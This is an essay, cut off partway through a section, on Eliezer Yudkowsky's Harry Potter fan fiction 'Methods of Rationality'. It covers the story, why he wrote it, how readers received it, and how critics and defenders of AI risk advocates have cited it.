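# Harry Potter fan fiction as an argument against AI risk advocates

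## What is Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality, and what has it to do with AI?

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a work of fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who was among the first people to argue that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Fan fiction means stories that readers write with another author's characters and setting, in this case the boarding school for wizards from J. K. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels. HPMOR has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and Yudkowsky published it free online, one or a few chapters at a time, between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015.

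Fan fiction has little prestige, and Yudkowsky knew it. The entry on *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in Fanlore, an encyclopedia that fans write about their own works, quotes him wondering after he finished the book whether to try something "even lower-status", such as erotic romance. Critics of AI risk advocates (people who argue in public that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity) have since cited the book as a reason not to take the advocates seriously. The strength of that reason depends partly on what the book contains and what Yudkowsky wanted it to achieve.

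### Yudkowsky and the groups around him

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It studies the danger from AI systems more capable than people, and it employed him while he wrote HPMOR. His views have not softened, and in September 2025 he published a non-fiction book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

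He also founded LessWrong, a website about how to reason better. Its core is the Sequences, his long series of essays on the mistakes people make in reasoning and how to catch them. The people who gathered around the site call themselves rationalists, though they have little to do with the older philosophical school of that name. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning skills, grew out of this community in 2012. Yudkowsky wrote some of the lessons for its first workshops, and he said in HPMOR's *Progress Update* of June 2012 that this work had delayed the next chapters.

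Effective altruism, or EA, is a separate movement with many of the same members. In *Progress Report, Nov 2014*, a page of notes to HPMOR's readers, Yudkowsky (2014) described it as trying to work out how much good each donated dollar does and to give where it does the most. He added that effective altruists disagree about whose good to count: people alive now, animals, or the far larger number of people who may live in the future. Those who care most about future people have tended to prioritize AI, because human extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

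### The story

HPMOR starts from one change to Rowling's world. Harry's aunt Petunia marries an Oxford professor instead of the bully she marries in the original, and the couple raise the orphaned Harry at home on science and science fiction. At eleven he learns that he is a wizard. He arrives at Hogwarts, a school of magic, determined to use experiments to find out how magic works, and recruits two classmates, Hermione Granger and Draco Malfoy, to help him. The book covers a single school year.

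The story gradually darkens. Harry grows close to a brilliant and cynical teacher, Professor Quirrell, who is secretly the murderous wizard Voldemort. A troll kills Hermione, and Harry swears to bring her back. Near the end, Quirrell captures Harry, reveals that he is Voldemort, and coerces him into helping to steal the Philosopher's Stone, promising Hermione's return as a reward. Together they revive her. Voldemort then orders Harry's death, and Harry escapes using magic he invented earlier in the year by applying modern physics to a school spell.

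In Gretta's 2025 interview, *HPMOR: The (Probably) Untold Lore*, Yudkowsky described Harry as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", and called the missing brakes one of the character's flaws. The story's preface on FanFiction.Net, which Fanlore reproduces, already included a warning that not everything Harry does "is a lesson in wisdom" and that characters' opinions outside science may not be the author's. Anyone quoting Harry as evidence of what Yudkowsky believes needs to take that warning into account.

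### How the book teaches reasoning

Yudkowsky named many chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* after ideas from psychology, economics and the philosophy of science. The first volume includes "The Planning Fallacy", named for the habit of underestimating how long one's projects will take, and "Positive Bias", named for the habit of testing a hunch only on cases that would confirm it. The second volume opens with "The Scientific Method" and has three chapters titled "Coordination Problems".

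In the opening chapters, for example, a letter from Hogwarts arrives and Harry's parents quarrel over whether magic can exist. Harry cites the physicist Richard Feynman's view that observation settles questions in science, and the family writes back to ask for a demonstration. Professor McGonagall visits and levitates Harry's father. Harry, who had thought magic absurdly improbable, immediately changes his mind.

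That change of mind follows Bayes' theorem, which is close to an emblem for the rationalist community. A reasoner starts with odds on a claim and multiplies them by the probability of the new evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, for illustration, that Harry puts the odds against magic at a million to one, and that seeing his father float is ten million times more likely if magic exists than if it doesn't. He should then put the odds at ten to one in favour of magic. Very strong evidence should change a reasoner's mind even about a claim that started out very improbable.

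In Chapter 4, "The Efficient Market Hypothesis", Harry learns that the wizards' bank will mint silver into coins for a fee of about five per cent, and that wizards exchange silver coins for gold ones at a rate far from the one in the outside world. He realises he could buy silver with gold outside, have the bank mint it, exchange the coins for gold, and repeat until outside prices moved enough to close the gap. The hypothesis in the chapter's title is that such easy profits do not last where many informed people are looking for them, so Harry can infer from the gap that few informed wizards are looking. In the next chapter he explains the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to attribute a stranger's behaviour to character when the situation would explain it.

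Yudkowsky also set his readers problems. He paused the story in the middle of Hermione's trial for attempted murder so that readers could work out how Harry might save her before he posted the answer. He later wrote in his notes that they had collectively found almost every element of the solution except the payment of money. He had taken that idea from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs, which are bargains people find offensive because they set a price on something sacred. He told readers that their job was "to outwit the universe, not the author", and complained that many had passed over simple answers for ingenious ones or assumed that he had planted false clues.

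Yudkowsky called that puzzle a dry run and posted the real one on 28 February 2015, in chapter 113. Harry is naked, holding only his wand, in front of Voldemort and 36 armed followers. Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to post a workable escape and promised a shorter and sadder ending if they failed.

### How much AI is in it

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* has very little to do with AI, and no computer program plays any part in its plot. 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*, a November 2023 article whose writer said he had not read the book, correctly described it as not explicitly about AI safety, but also as set in a world where artificial intelligence exists, which could mislead readers.

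The Sorting Hat, the enchanted hat that assigns new pupils to their houses, is the closest thing in the story to a thinking machine. In the two chapters called "Self Awareness", it becomes conscious because Harry wonders whether it is, and the two of them discuss what that means. Fanlore quotes an irritated reader who saw the scene as a disguised lecture on machine consciousness. The story also contains an in-joke for people who know Yudkowsky's technical writing, though readers can follow the plot without it. The magic mirror that guards the Philosopher's Stone has an inscription that, read backwards, says it shows the viewer's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is Yudkowsky's 2004 term for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, which he thought might be a goal to give a very powerful AI.

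Several of the book's themes, however, apply easily to AI. The closest parallel is the danger of a clever person who means well. Prophecies foretell that Harry will endanger the world. Voldemort, who intends to go on living in it, takes them seriously enough to force Harry into an Unbreakable Vow, a magical promise that nobody can violate, never to risk destroying the world. He then tries to kill Harry anyway. The villain thus imposes the book's strictest safety measure on its hero, who is intelligent and well-intentioned but lacks restraint. The vow later also stops Harry from sharing the secrets of magic with everyone, as he had wanted to do.

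At least one reader connected the story to AI while it was still running. One argument put forward for saving Harry in chapter 113 was that technological progress would eventually produce a dangerous artificial general intelligence (a machine that can do most of what a human mind can), and that Harry, who understood science and had just taken the vow, was the best person to prevent it.

Dangerous knowledge is a second theme that carries over. In HPMOR, the wizard Merlin long ago laid down an Interdict that stops anyone from learning the most powerful spells from books, so they can pass only from one living mind to another. Yudkowsky gave Gretta a history in which magic repeatedly comes close to destroying civilisation, powerful wizards cast a spell to weaken it, and later generations find the loopholes. He presented this history as a way of making sense of Rowling's rather arbitrary magic,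 though it is easy to read as an argument about technology. He insisted that the real explanation for her system was that she had made it up for a children's book.

Harry also refuses to accept death as natural or good. He recognises the Dementors, the soul-sucking prison guards of Rowling's books, as shadows of death and learns to destroy them, and the story closes with his plan to use the Philosopher's Stone to restore people's health and youth. This theme is more loosely linked to AI. A reader convinced that every death is a loss worth fighting may find human extinction more urgent, but may also become impatient for the medicine that advanced AI might bring. A hostile reviewer, the pseudonymous su3su2u1, pointed out in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review* that the character who overcomes death is the villain, while the plot treats Harry's own attempts as a threat to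 the world.

### Why he wrote it

404 Media stated, without citing a source, that Yudkowsky wrote HPMOR "explicitly as a recruiting tool". Later in the article, it made the milder claim that he wrote it to expose people to rational thinking. That is a different purpose, because a person can learn about the planning fallacy without joining anything.

Yudkowsky's best-known account of the story's origin suggests otherwise, but it explains only why he wrote about Harry Potter, not why he kept writing for five years. He told David Whelan, who interviewed him for Vice in March 2015, that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence inside my mind". He added that if he had to find reasons after the fact, one would be the large number of potential readers who already knew Rowling's world, which suggests that he wanted an audience.

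An author's note is better evidence of Yudkowsky's motives because he wrote it near the start of the project. In it he said that he had begun the story partly because he was stuck on a non-fiction book about rationality, and that "my top priority was to have fun writing again". This fits his reflections after the last chapter, where he called it a mistake to have stopped treating HPMOR as "a wacky fanfiction I was doing in my downtime". In the 2025 interview, which is about character and plot, he gives no further motive.

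But Yudkowsky also used the preface and notes he attached to the story to promote his other writing and related organizations. In the preface he pointed readers to job openings at "a related nonprofit". In one appeal he asked them to spread the book by blog and word of mouth for the sake of rationality, and then to read the Sequences, "the true existence of which this fic is but a shadow". In his notes of spring 2012 he advertised workshops by CFAR, then called the Center for Modern Rationality, along with a summer camp for mathematically gifted teenagers and the Singularity Institute's annual conference. He also offered cash prizes for exercises that would teach rationality, and at one stage released chapters faster in return for donations. In 2014 he told readers that his employer, MIRI, had judged it "a wise use of my time" for him to spend a month drafting the ending in a remote house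 in North Carolina, at an anonymous sponsor's expense. In the same note he wrote that he had a warm feeling whenever he heard of someone who had come to effective altruism through the book.

People who knew Yudkowsky or his circle concluded that the story was meant to help the cause of AI safety. James Miller, an economist at Smith College who had given money to the Singularity Institute, called HPMOR an "excellent marketing strategy" in his 2012 book *Singularity Rising*. He argued that Yudkowsky's warnings about AI sound like pseudoscience to most people at first, and that readers who had already learned to think more carefully would judge them more fairly. Miller also thought it "profoundly arrogant" to assume that more rational people would come to share one's own opinions, though on AI he agreed with Yudkowsky. Looking back after fifteen years, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*,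 an entry from the blog Astral Codex Ten, joked that Yudkowsky had decided the best way to "something something AI safety" was to write Harry Potter fan fiction. The vague wording reflects a general uncertainty about how the fan fiction was supposed to help.

Yudkowsky wanted to gather people around the AI problem before he wrote the novel. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Metz, a reporter, was amazed that Yudkowsky had set out in the early 2000s to create a community alert to the dangers of AI and had succeeded. Yudkowsky therefore probably noticed how a popular story could help the cause, but this doesn't show that he began the novel for that reason.

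These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The evidence fits quite well with Yudkowsky starting the story for fun and later, once it had thousands of readers, using it for promotion. By 2012 at the latest, he was steadily promoting rationality training and the organisations around it. In the text itself he openly promoted a way of thinking, and AI came in mainly through the notices published alongside. "Recruiting tool" is therefore a fair description of one use he made of the book, but no statement of his supports the claim that he wrote it "explicitly" for that purpose.

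### What readers made of it

The story found many readers. By the spring of 2012, three years before it ended, it had 9.4 million page views on FanFiction.Net, counting every visit to every chapter, and more than 17,000 reader reviews, according to Yudkowsky's notes. It had nearly 33,000 reviews by early 2017, according to Fanlore. Volunteers recorded the whole book as a podcast with 110 voice actors.

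Some of the praise for Methods of Rationality came from people with no obvious stake in the rationalist community. The science fiction novelist David Brin, a Hugo Award winner, told The Atlantic in 2011 that it was "a terrific series, subtle and dramatic and stimulating". The legal scholar William Baude, writing in The Washington Post in 2014, called it the best Harry Potter book ever written, including Rowling's own.

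Other readers could not stand it. Some fans resented what they saw as an advertisement for the author's institute disguised as fan fiction, and some were angrier still to learn that he had started writing it without having read past the third of Rowling's seven books. One reader quoted on Fanlore compared it to Ayn Rand's novels, in which characters with the correct philosophy defeat those without it.

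su3su2u1 wrote the most thorough attack, a chapter-by-chapter review that gives the book 1.5 stars out of 5. The reviewer, who mentions having taught physics to undergraduates, says that the action scenes move well and that some of the reworkings of Rowling's plot are clever, but complains mainly that a book meant to teach science gets the science wrong. When McGonagall turns into a cat, Harry protests that she has broken the conservation of energy, and that this destroys unitarity and would allow signals faster than light. Unitarity is the rule in quantum mechanics that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. As su3su2u1 notes, it can hold even where energy is not conserved. Energy conservation follows from the laws of physics being the same at all times. McGonagall had also already broken the conservation of energy a minute earlier, when she levitated Harry's father. The reviewer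 is right that the book gets the physics wrong, despite the promise in the preface that "all science mentioned is real science".

su3su2u1's second criticism is that Harry is supposed to be an experimenter but mostly looks at a problem, thinks hard and announces the answer, in a world the author has made foolish enough for him to be right. In the gold and silver scheme, for example, the wizards' bank has to be badly run for an eleven-year-old to spot the flaw in an afternoon.

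Admirers noticed the lecturing too. Reinhardt (2015), in *Freethought #Fridayreads*, warmly recommended the book to anyone who liked both Rowling and the astronomer Carl Sagan. But he advised them to put up with the first half dozen chapters, until the author stopped being "so openly preachy".

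## Who has cited the fan fiction against AI risk advocates, and what did they say?

Critics writing about AI risk bring up HPMOR for four main reasons. Some want to show that Yudkowsky is an amateur, and some that the people who agree with him are a fandom. Others present the book as a tool for indoctrination or, more mildly, recruitment. Some mention it only because it is surprising that a man who predicts human extinction wrote it, and argue nothing from it. Few of them explain how a novel could bear on whether AI is dangerous, so their exact words matter.

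### The forums and the outside view

Much of the early mockery came from forums where people gathered to laugh at the rationalists. The best known, SneerClub, began on Reddit in the 2010s, and its regulars later moved to their own site. In a later thread there, one commenter recalled giving up on HPMOR after fewer than five chapters because Harry was so smug. The commenter then attacked the scheme for trading gold against silver, arguing that some wizard would surely have noticed the price gap, and went on to "guarantee" that Yudkowsky never researches the theories he teaches. The commenter said the scheme was the only example they had to hand. A second commenter thought that a better writer would have made a story out of why wizards leave the gap open, and that Yudkowsky includes the science to show how clever he and his friends are.

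This is the simplest form of the amateur charge, that a careless novelist is probably a careless thinker. Nobody in the exchange applied it to AI. Another commenter on the forum came closer to doing so, in reply to a writer who had called the danger from AI the "speculative fan fiction" of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The commenter objected that the fan fiction was really Yudkowsky's, that he had copied it from older science fiction, and that Altman had only popularised it to generate hype. In this second exchange, "fan fiction" is a rude name for the prediction about AI rather than a reference to the Harry Potter story.

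At least one journalist in the 2010s was simply puzzled by the fan fiction. David Whelan interviewed Yudkowsky for Vice as the story was ending. His article, *The Harry Potter Fan Fiction Author*, opens with "something weird happening in the world of Harry Potter" and then turns to the story's 26,000 reviews and fan-made audiobook.

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, made the best case for judging AI risk advocates by such oddities, though he never mentioned Harry Potter. He made it in a talk at a web developers' conference in Zagreb and posted the text as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his site, Idle Words. He began with eleven direct objections to the idea that a machine could quickly make itself far cleverer than people and take over. One was that even someone as brilliant as Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier.

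Cegłowski then turned to what he called the outside view. He imagined people in funny robes coming to the door to argue that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour the listener may be unable to fault their case, but the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything the listener knows about such groups suggests a cult. Cegłowski thought this should count for something even when the listener has no answer to the argument. He supported the point with an observation by Scott Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten. As a young man, Alexander had found one crank history of the world after another completely convincing, and then each rebuttal convincing too. Because the histories contradicted one another, he concluded that his sense of being convinced was a poor guide. Cegłowski thought losing an argument to believers in superintelligence proved little, since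 many of them were "freakishly smart" and could argue anyone into the ground.

As evidence about the believers, Cegłowski cited rich men who think they are Batman and "AI cosplay", his term for people who start behaving as they imagine a superhuman AI would. He objected to an ethics in which "a few lone heroes are charged with saving the world". That is a fair summary of HPMOR's plot, and Cegłowski knew some of Yudkowsky's other writing, since he quoted the definition of coherent extrapolated volition and called it "very poetic". He recommended better science fiction as a remedy, particularly Stanisław Lem's novels. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recirculated the talk almost ten years later, including its description of AI risk as "Religion 2.0".

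### Coverage in 2023 and the Shear episode

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, also mentioned AI risk advocates' ties to other communities, though only in parentheses. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces his complaint that people who discuss the threat share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He was criticizing how they argue, by stacking one doubtful assumption on another in a long chain of abstract reasoning. He added that their discussions had lost touch with every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination", but he was writing about forecasts, not fan fiction.

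The same year, Ellen Huet wrote about HPMOR in Bloomberg Businessweek. She introduced it through Sonia Joseph, who had read it as a teenager and later went into AI research. Huet's article presents the book as Joseph's way into the community.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and within days appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. 404 Media pointed out that his name appears in HPMOR. Near the end of the story, a Gryffindor pupil called Emmett Shear plays as Seeker, a position in the wizards' broomstick sport, until he "fell off a possibly malfunctioning broomstick". Yudkowsky gave such cameos to people who had drawn fan art for the story, or whose friends had. Shear had described his cameo on Twitter as a "birthday gift".

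The article's writer inferred from all this that OpenAI's choice of Shear "makes sense", since the board was made up mainly of people terrified of an AI apocalypse and he knows Yudkowsky's arguments and agrees with them. The cameo supports only a little of that. Together with Shear's posts about following the instalments as they came out and rereading the book in 2022, it shows that he had been an enthusiast for years. For his opinions about AI, the writer relied on a podcast in which Shear said "I buy his doom argument" and put the probability of doom between 5 and 50 per cent. Shear contrasted this with Yudkowsky's near certainty, so he agreed only in part. Anyone who had heard the podcast could have drawn the same conclusion about the board without knowing that the novel existed.

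The writer said candidly of the book, "I have not read it and cannot even attempt to summarize it". But the article also makes the unsourced claim about a recruiting tool, and mentions a grant for giving copies to winners of mathematics olympiads. The podcast episode that followed, 404 Media's *OpenAI, Harry Potter Fanfic, and Hackers Who Gamble*, came with a stronger claim, that the story was "written deliberately as a recruiting tool to the effective altruist movement". Yudkowsky cannot have started it for that reason, at least not in those terms, because he posted the first chapters in February 2010 and the movement adopted its name only in late 2011.

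404 Media's podcast episode *Disney Copyright, Singing Xi, and the Wizarding World of Effective Altruists* partly explains why the site led with Harry Potter fan fiction during a corporate crisis. One of its journalists said that nobody on the staff was "actively sourced up at OpenAI", so they could not break news about who would run the company. Shear's posts and the text of HPMOR, however, were public. The podcast's introduction promised "a unique angle on the OpenAI drama".

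TechCrunch's *What does a Harry Potter fanfic have to do with OpenAI?*, published on 21 November 2023, opens with an anecdote about the writer falling violently ill while listening to the fan-made audio version, though the writer did not blame the story. The opening is a joke about an unlikely connection and makes no argument against anyone. Emmett Shear was OpenAI's interim chief executive for only a few days before Sam Altman returned.

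### The critics of 2025

Robert Evans, host of the podcast Behind the Bastards, made the harshest claim about the book. In 2025 he devoted four episodes to the Zizians, a small group with roots in the rationalist community that authorities have linked to several killings, including the killing of a US Border Patrol agent that January. According to *Rationalism and EA on the Behind the Bastards podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the first episode "How Harry Potter Fanfic Inspired a Death Cult" and subtitled the last "Exactly How Harry Potter Fanfic Killed A Border Patrol Agent".

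Taken literally, the titles mean that a novel caused a man's death. Evans was apparently more careful in the episodes. According to the post, he distinguished cultish behaviour from conditions in which people easily end up in cults, and he stressed that rationality is not a cult. He also spent much of the first three episodes on the Bay Area scene, CFAR and ideas that the group took to extremes. The fan fiction in the titles seems to stand for all of that background, presumably because mentioning it gets listeners to click.

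Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna present a podcast that critiques claims about AI. They often called certain documents bad fan fiction, including *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years, and a Google DeepMind paper on "dangerous capabilities". Bender explained the comparison in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025).

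Bender observed that writers of fan fiction can skip much of the work of building a world, because their readers already know it and care about the characters. But few people outside the fandom will want to read the result. She had the same experience with the two documents. They depended on an imagined future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and like-minded writers had already laid out, and they made sense only to people familiar with it. *AI 2027*, in her view, was written by people so deep in their own fandom that they probably could not see it as one.

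Bender defended fan fiction, which she said can be "well-crafted and joyful". She withdrew the word "bad" because an outsider to the fandom could not judge. She proposed "dishonest or disguised fan fiction" instead, because she thought the authors were presenting derivative stories as original science or policy advice. She did not mention HPMOR, but it would not be dishonest or disguised by her standard, since Yudkowsky posted it on a fan fiction site with Harry Potter's name in the title.

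Watkins (2025) was less courteous in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Gareth Watkins's New Statesman review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then newly published by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He opened by saying that Yudkowsky had spent two decades influencing some of the most powerful people in the world "through blogging and fanfiction". He later gave HPMOR's length as 661,619 words, summarized its plot as Harry defeating Voldemort "with facts and logic", and mentioned it alongside a later collaborative story that Yudkowsky himself calls a "BDSM decision theory D&D fic", meaning a story of sexual domination set in the world of the game Dungeons & Dragons. The line about facts and logic is an old internet joke, and it is partly true of the physics-inspired spell that saves Harry.

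Watkins concluded that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody. Besides the fan fiction, Watkins cited Yudkowsky's childhood boasts about his own intelligence, the company he keeps, and the fact that the best chapters of the new book are a science fiction story about an AI called Sable. Like Cegłowski, Watkins thought Yudkowsky's whole circle had read the wrong things, and he named *Finnegans Wake* among the novels they had missed.

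Watkins wrote, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all." He theorized that Yudkowsky had never really been writing about AI but about death, especially after his younger brother died in 2004 at the age of nineteen. HPMOR would have been strong evidence for this, since its hero refuses to accept that anyone has to die, but Watkins cited the eulogy for the brother instead and used the novel only as a joke.

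Lee Konstantinou, a novelist who teaches English at the University of Maryland, reviewed the same book for Arc magazine in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*. He gave the fan fiction far more weight and reached the opposite conclusion about the author. His subtitle is "AI doomerism as fan fiction", and he wrote that Yudkowsky had produced millions of words of fan fiction "to communicate his worldview and fears". He separately mentioned that Yudkowsky has no degrees and did no conventional AI research.

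But Konstantinou's use of the metaphor changed as he went on. If Yudkowsky is "our greatest writer of fan fiction", he argued, then everyone increasingly lives inside a story Yudkowsky helped to write, because the most powerful men in Silicon Valley now describe their work in his vocabulary. By the end, the "glorified writer of fan fiction" had become almost an example to follow, since citizens who do not want the future AI companies have planned will have to imagine other futures. In between, Konstantinou wrote that "discounting them would be a mistake".

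Konstantinou's objections to Yudkowsky and Soares were about their reasoning and did not depend on HPMOR. They hold that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps with nearly everything. Konstantinou replied that seeking some power is different from seeking as much as possible. His wish to cross the street does not oblige him to conquer the city, even if conquest would make the crossing slightly easier. He also thought they confused the huge number of preferences a mind could have with the ones a particular AI is likely to have when they made their comparison with evolution.

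### Critics who used something else

Some of the most powerful opponents of AI risk advocates have little need for HPMOR. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using a billion dollars to turn the public against AI. This is also a charge of indoctrination, but through money rather than fan fiction.

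In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) addressed Yudkowsky's non-fiction rather than his fan fiction. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and their critics had told them they would destroy the world. They complained that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer, only "a central figure", Yudkowsky, and then turned to the book in which he and Soares make the case for extinction. Chilson (2026) also addressed that case in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of the book for the libertarian magazine Reason. He called the claim extraordinary and complained that the book offered "a daisy chain" of thought experiments instead of extraordinary evidence.

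Adam Becker, a science writer, came a little closer to the fan fiction argument in The Atlantic. In the passages that Konstantinou quotes, he called Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots" for the technology industry and conceded that worrying about extinction can "generate some enjoyable escapism". People often call fantasy novels escapist, but Becker's complaint was that this escapism distracts from more ordinary and more serious harms.

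Other writers have cited a different embarrassment. In The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the writer says that, try as he might, he keeps thinking of the "community of nerds" they belong to, which also produced Roko's Basilisk. The basilisk is a thought experiment, first posted on LessWrong, about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and failed to help create it. He could have made the same remark about HPMOR. But he offers it as a confession about his own reading, then argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's case depends on machines being conscious more than they admit.

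### How the cases sort

Eight of these critics or outlets mentioned fan fiction, counting Bender, who used it only as a comparison. Several used it in more than one way.

| Critic | Year | What the fan fiction is there to do |
|---|---|---|
| Commenters on SneerClub's successor | undated | Show an amateur |
| Huet | 2023 | Show a reader's way in |
| 404 Media | 2023 | Show recruitment; colour |
| TechCrunch | 2023 | Colour |
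| Evans | 2025 | Show indoctrination |
| Bender | 2025 | Show a fandom |
| Watkins | 2025 | Show an amateur; show influence |
| Konstantinou | 2025 | Colour; show influence |

Five of the eight sources present the book as a way of winning people over. Only Evans went as far as alleging indoctrination, and did so in titles. 404 Media wrote of recruitment, Huet described one reader, and Watkins and Konstantinou mentioned the book's influence in passing. Three sources use the book for colour, and two use it to make the charge of amateurism.

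The sample of eight is small and incomplete. It contains English-language journalism, a newsletter, a podcast and one forum, but almost nothing from social media, where one-line jibes about Harry Potter are most likely to appear. The amateur charge would probably rank higher in a fuller count. The fandom charge may also be more common than this sample suggests, since people can call AI risk a fandom without mentioning a particular book.

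The two most hostile uses of HPMOR are in tension. Critics who say it drew talented people into a cause imply that it was effective, but those who call its author an amateur usually suggest that nobody competent would listen to him. Watkins made both points in one review. He could reply that his complaint was precisely that unserious people often acquire influence.

### What the advocates and their friends reply

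Some of the jokes about the book come from Yudkowsky's own side. Konstantinou quotes a LessWrong comment in which Alexander joked that the future of humanity lay "in the hands of a guy who writes crossover fan-fiction" (a crossover combines characters or settings from different works). Alexander has taken the danger from AI seriously for years, so he evidently saw how the fan fiction looked but did not think it settled whether the danger was real.

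LessWrong members have also discussed whether to apologise for the fan fiction. When someone drafted a welcome page for newcomers that recommended HPMOR, a commenter objected that any mention of the book had to acknowledge that fan fiction is "kind of weird and silly", or newcomers would be confused and perhaps anxious. The commenter wanted the page to explain that the story came about more or less by accident, because borrowing another writer's world makes writing easier, and to include praise from well-read people so that the recommendation would not look like loyalty.

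Another participant replied that the feeling behind this request was partly a distortion, and that a page that accommodated it might make it worse. The participant suggested imagining recommending a different book and seeing whether the urge to apologise remained. On this view, the urge would vanish for *The Brothers Karamazov*, but some of it would reasonably remain for a preachy novel aimed at teenagers, because people expect such novels to contain shallower ideas than the classics do. Fan fiction would deserve about as much of a disclaimer as fiction for teenagers, for the same reason. Another commenter doubted that expecting fan fiction to be badly written was a distortion. Even the book's admirers therefore disagreed about whether outsiders are wrong to smile at it.

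They have not hidden it, either. In 2025 the organiser Gretta introduced a long interview about HPMOR's characters and magic by asking readers to pre-order *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This suggests that Gretta did not see the fan fiction as a liability, though the interview's audience had already read and liked the story.

Rationalists responded to Cegłowski's outside-view argument by complaining that it was unfair. One asked whether he would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience with an hour to prepare a response. This is a good question about his eleven objections, several of which Bostrom had anticipated. But it doesn't answer the outside-view argument, which holds that a clever opponent's ability to respond should not reassure anybody.

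The most direct reply to this kind of mockery came from the columnist Jesse Singal. In *Will AI Kill You?*, from late September 2026, he listed several bad arguments in the debate and called one of them "The Weirdo Argument". He agreed that many people who worry about AI are odd, and mentioned polyamory and sex parties in Berkeley, though not Harry Potter. But he wrote that the oddness "shouldn't be used as a shortcut for discounting their claims". He also disclosed that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved.

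Singal was responding to a New York Times column by the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport had argued that apocalyptic talk from the heads of AI companies reveals little about their technology, since it is "representative of how Rationalists always think about A.I.", and had pointed to calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia. Singal answered that Huang has more reason than anyone alive to oppose a panic. If the background of the worried people counts against them, the financial interests of the unworried should count too. Newport still has a point, because a prediction of disaster tells a listener less when it comes from people who have always predicted disaster than when it comes from someone who never has.

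Alexander's quarrel with Pinker in the autumn of 2026 concerns personal attacks more generally. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate after reading his social media posts. Pinker declined, denied having attacked anyone personally, and set out four arguments against superintelligence. In an open letter, Alexander answered the arguments and then criticized Pinker's conduct, which he called "dishonorable". He clearly regards sneering at people who hold a view as a separate offence from being wrong about it. That would include a joke about fan fiction offered in place of an argument, but not Alexander's own joke.

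### Whether the ridicule cost them a hearing

Critics have tried to persuade people not to listen to the advocates. Watkins said explicitly that people should stop treating Yudkowsky as serious. But none of the critics or advocates quoted here names an editor, politician or donor who turned an advocate away because of HPMOR, and none offers a survey or experiment on how the book affects opinions of AI risk.

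Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, said in an October 2026 interview that Yudkowsky had made it harder for her to work on AI safety in public (Shapira, *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*). She accused him of acting in ways that "alienate and damage the reputation of the cause", and was angry about a photograph he had posed for with Aella, a well-known writer on sex. Elmore is in a position to notice whether embarrassing associations harm the cause, and her complaint makes it more believable that they do, but it does not show that the Harry Potter story is one of them. The Effective Altruism Forum post about Evans's podcast is weaker evidence of the same kind. It recommended the series as a good picture of how outsiders see the two communities, which suggests that the fan fiction has become part of that picture.

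AI risk advocates have received a great deal of attention. Singal notes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller. By September 2026, a worried researcher's resignation from Anthropic, a leading AI company, was enough to set off a wave of coverage. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted an episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. The panel dismayed them, and they called it part of his "descent into doomerism". Because they oppose the advocates, they had no motive to exaggerate the advocates' success.

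Even so, the panel is limited as evidence about HPMOR. The guest they singled out by name was Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute and had no part in writing the book. Ridicule might hurt Yudkowsky without affecting a physics professor. And people whom the fan fiction puts off at the start are unlikely to write an article explaining that they stopped listening, so this harm could be considerable and still leave little evidence.

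## Does writing fan fiction show that the author is an amateur?

The charge that Yudkowsky is an amateur has a crude version and a careful one, and people who make it rarely say which they mean. The crude version is short:

- Yudkowsky wrote Harry Potter fan fiction.
- Therefore, what he claims about AI is false.

The careful version begins with a reader who has no technical training:

- A layperson cannot check technical claims about advanced AI.
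- A layperson therefore has to judge the person who makes them.
- This person's best-known work is fan fiction, which suggests that he is an amateur.
- Therefore, a layperson should give his claims little weight.

### The crude version

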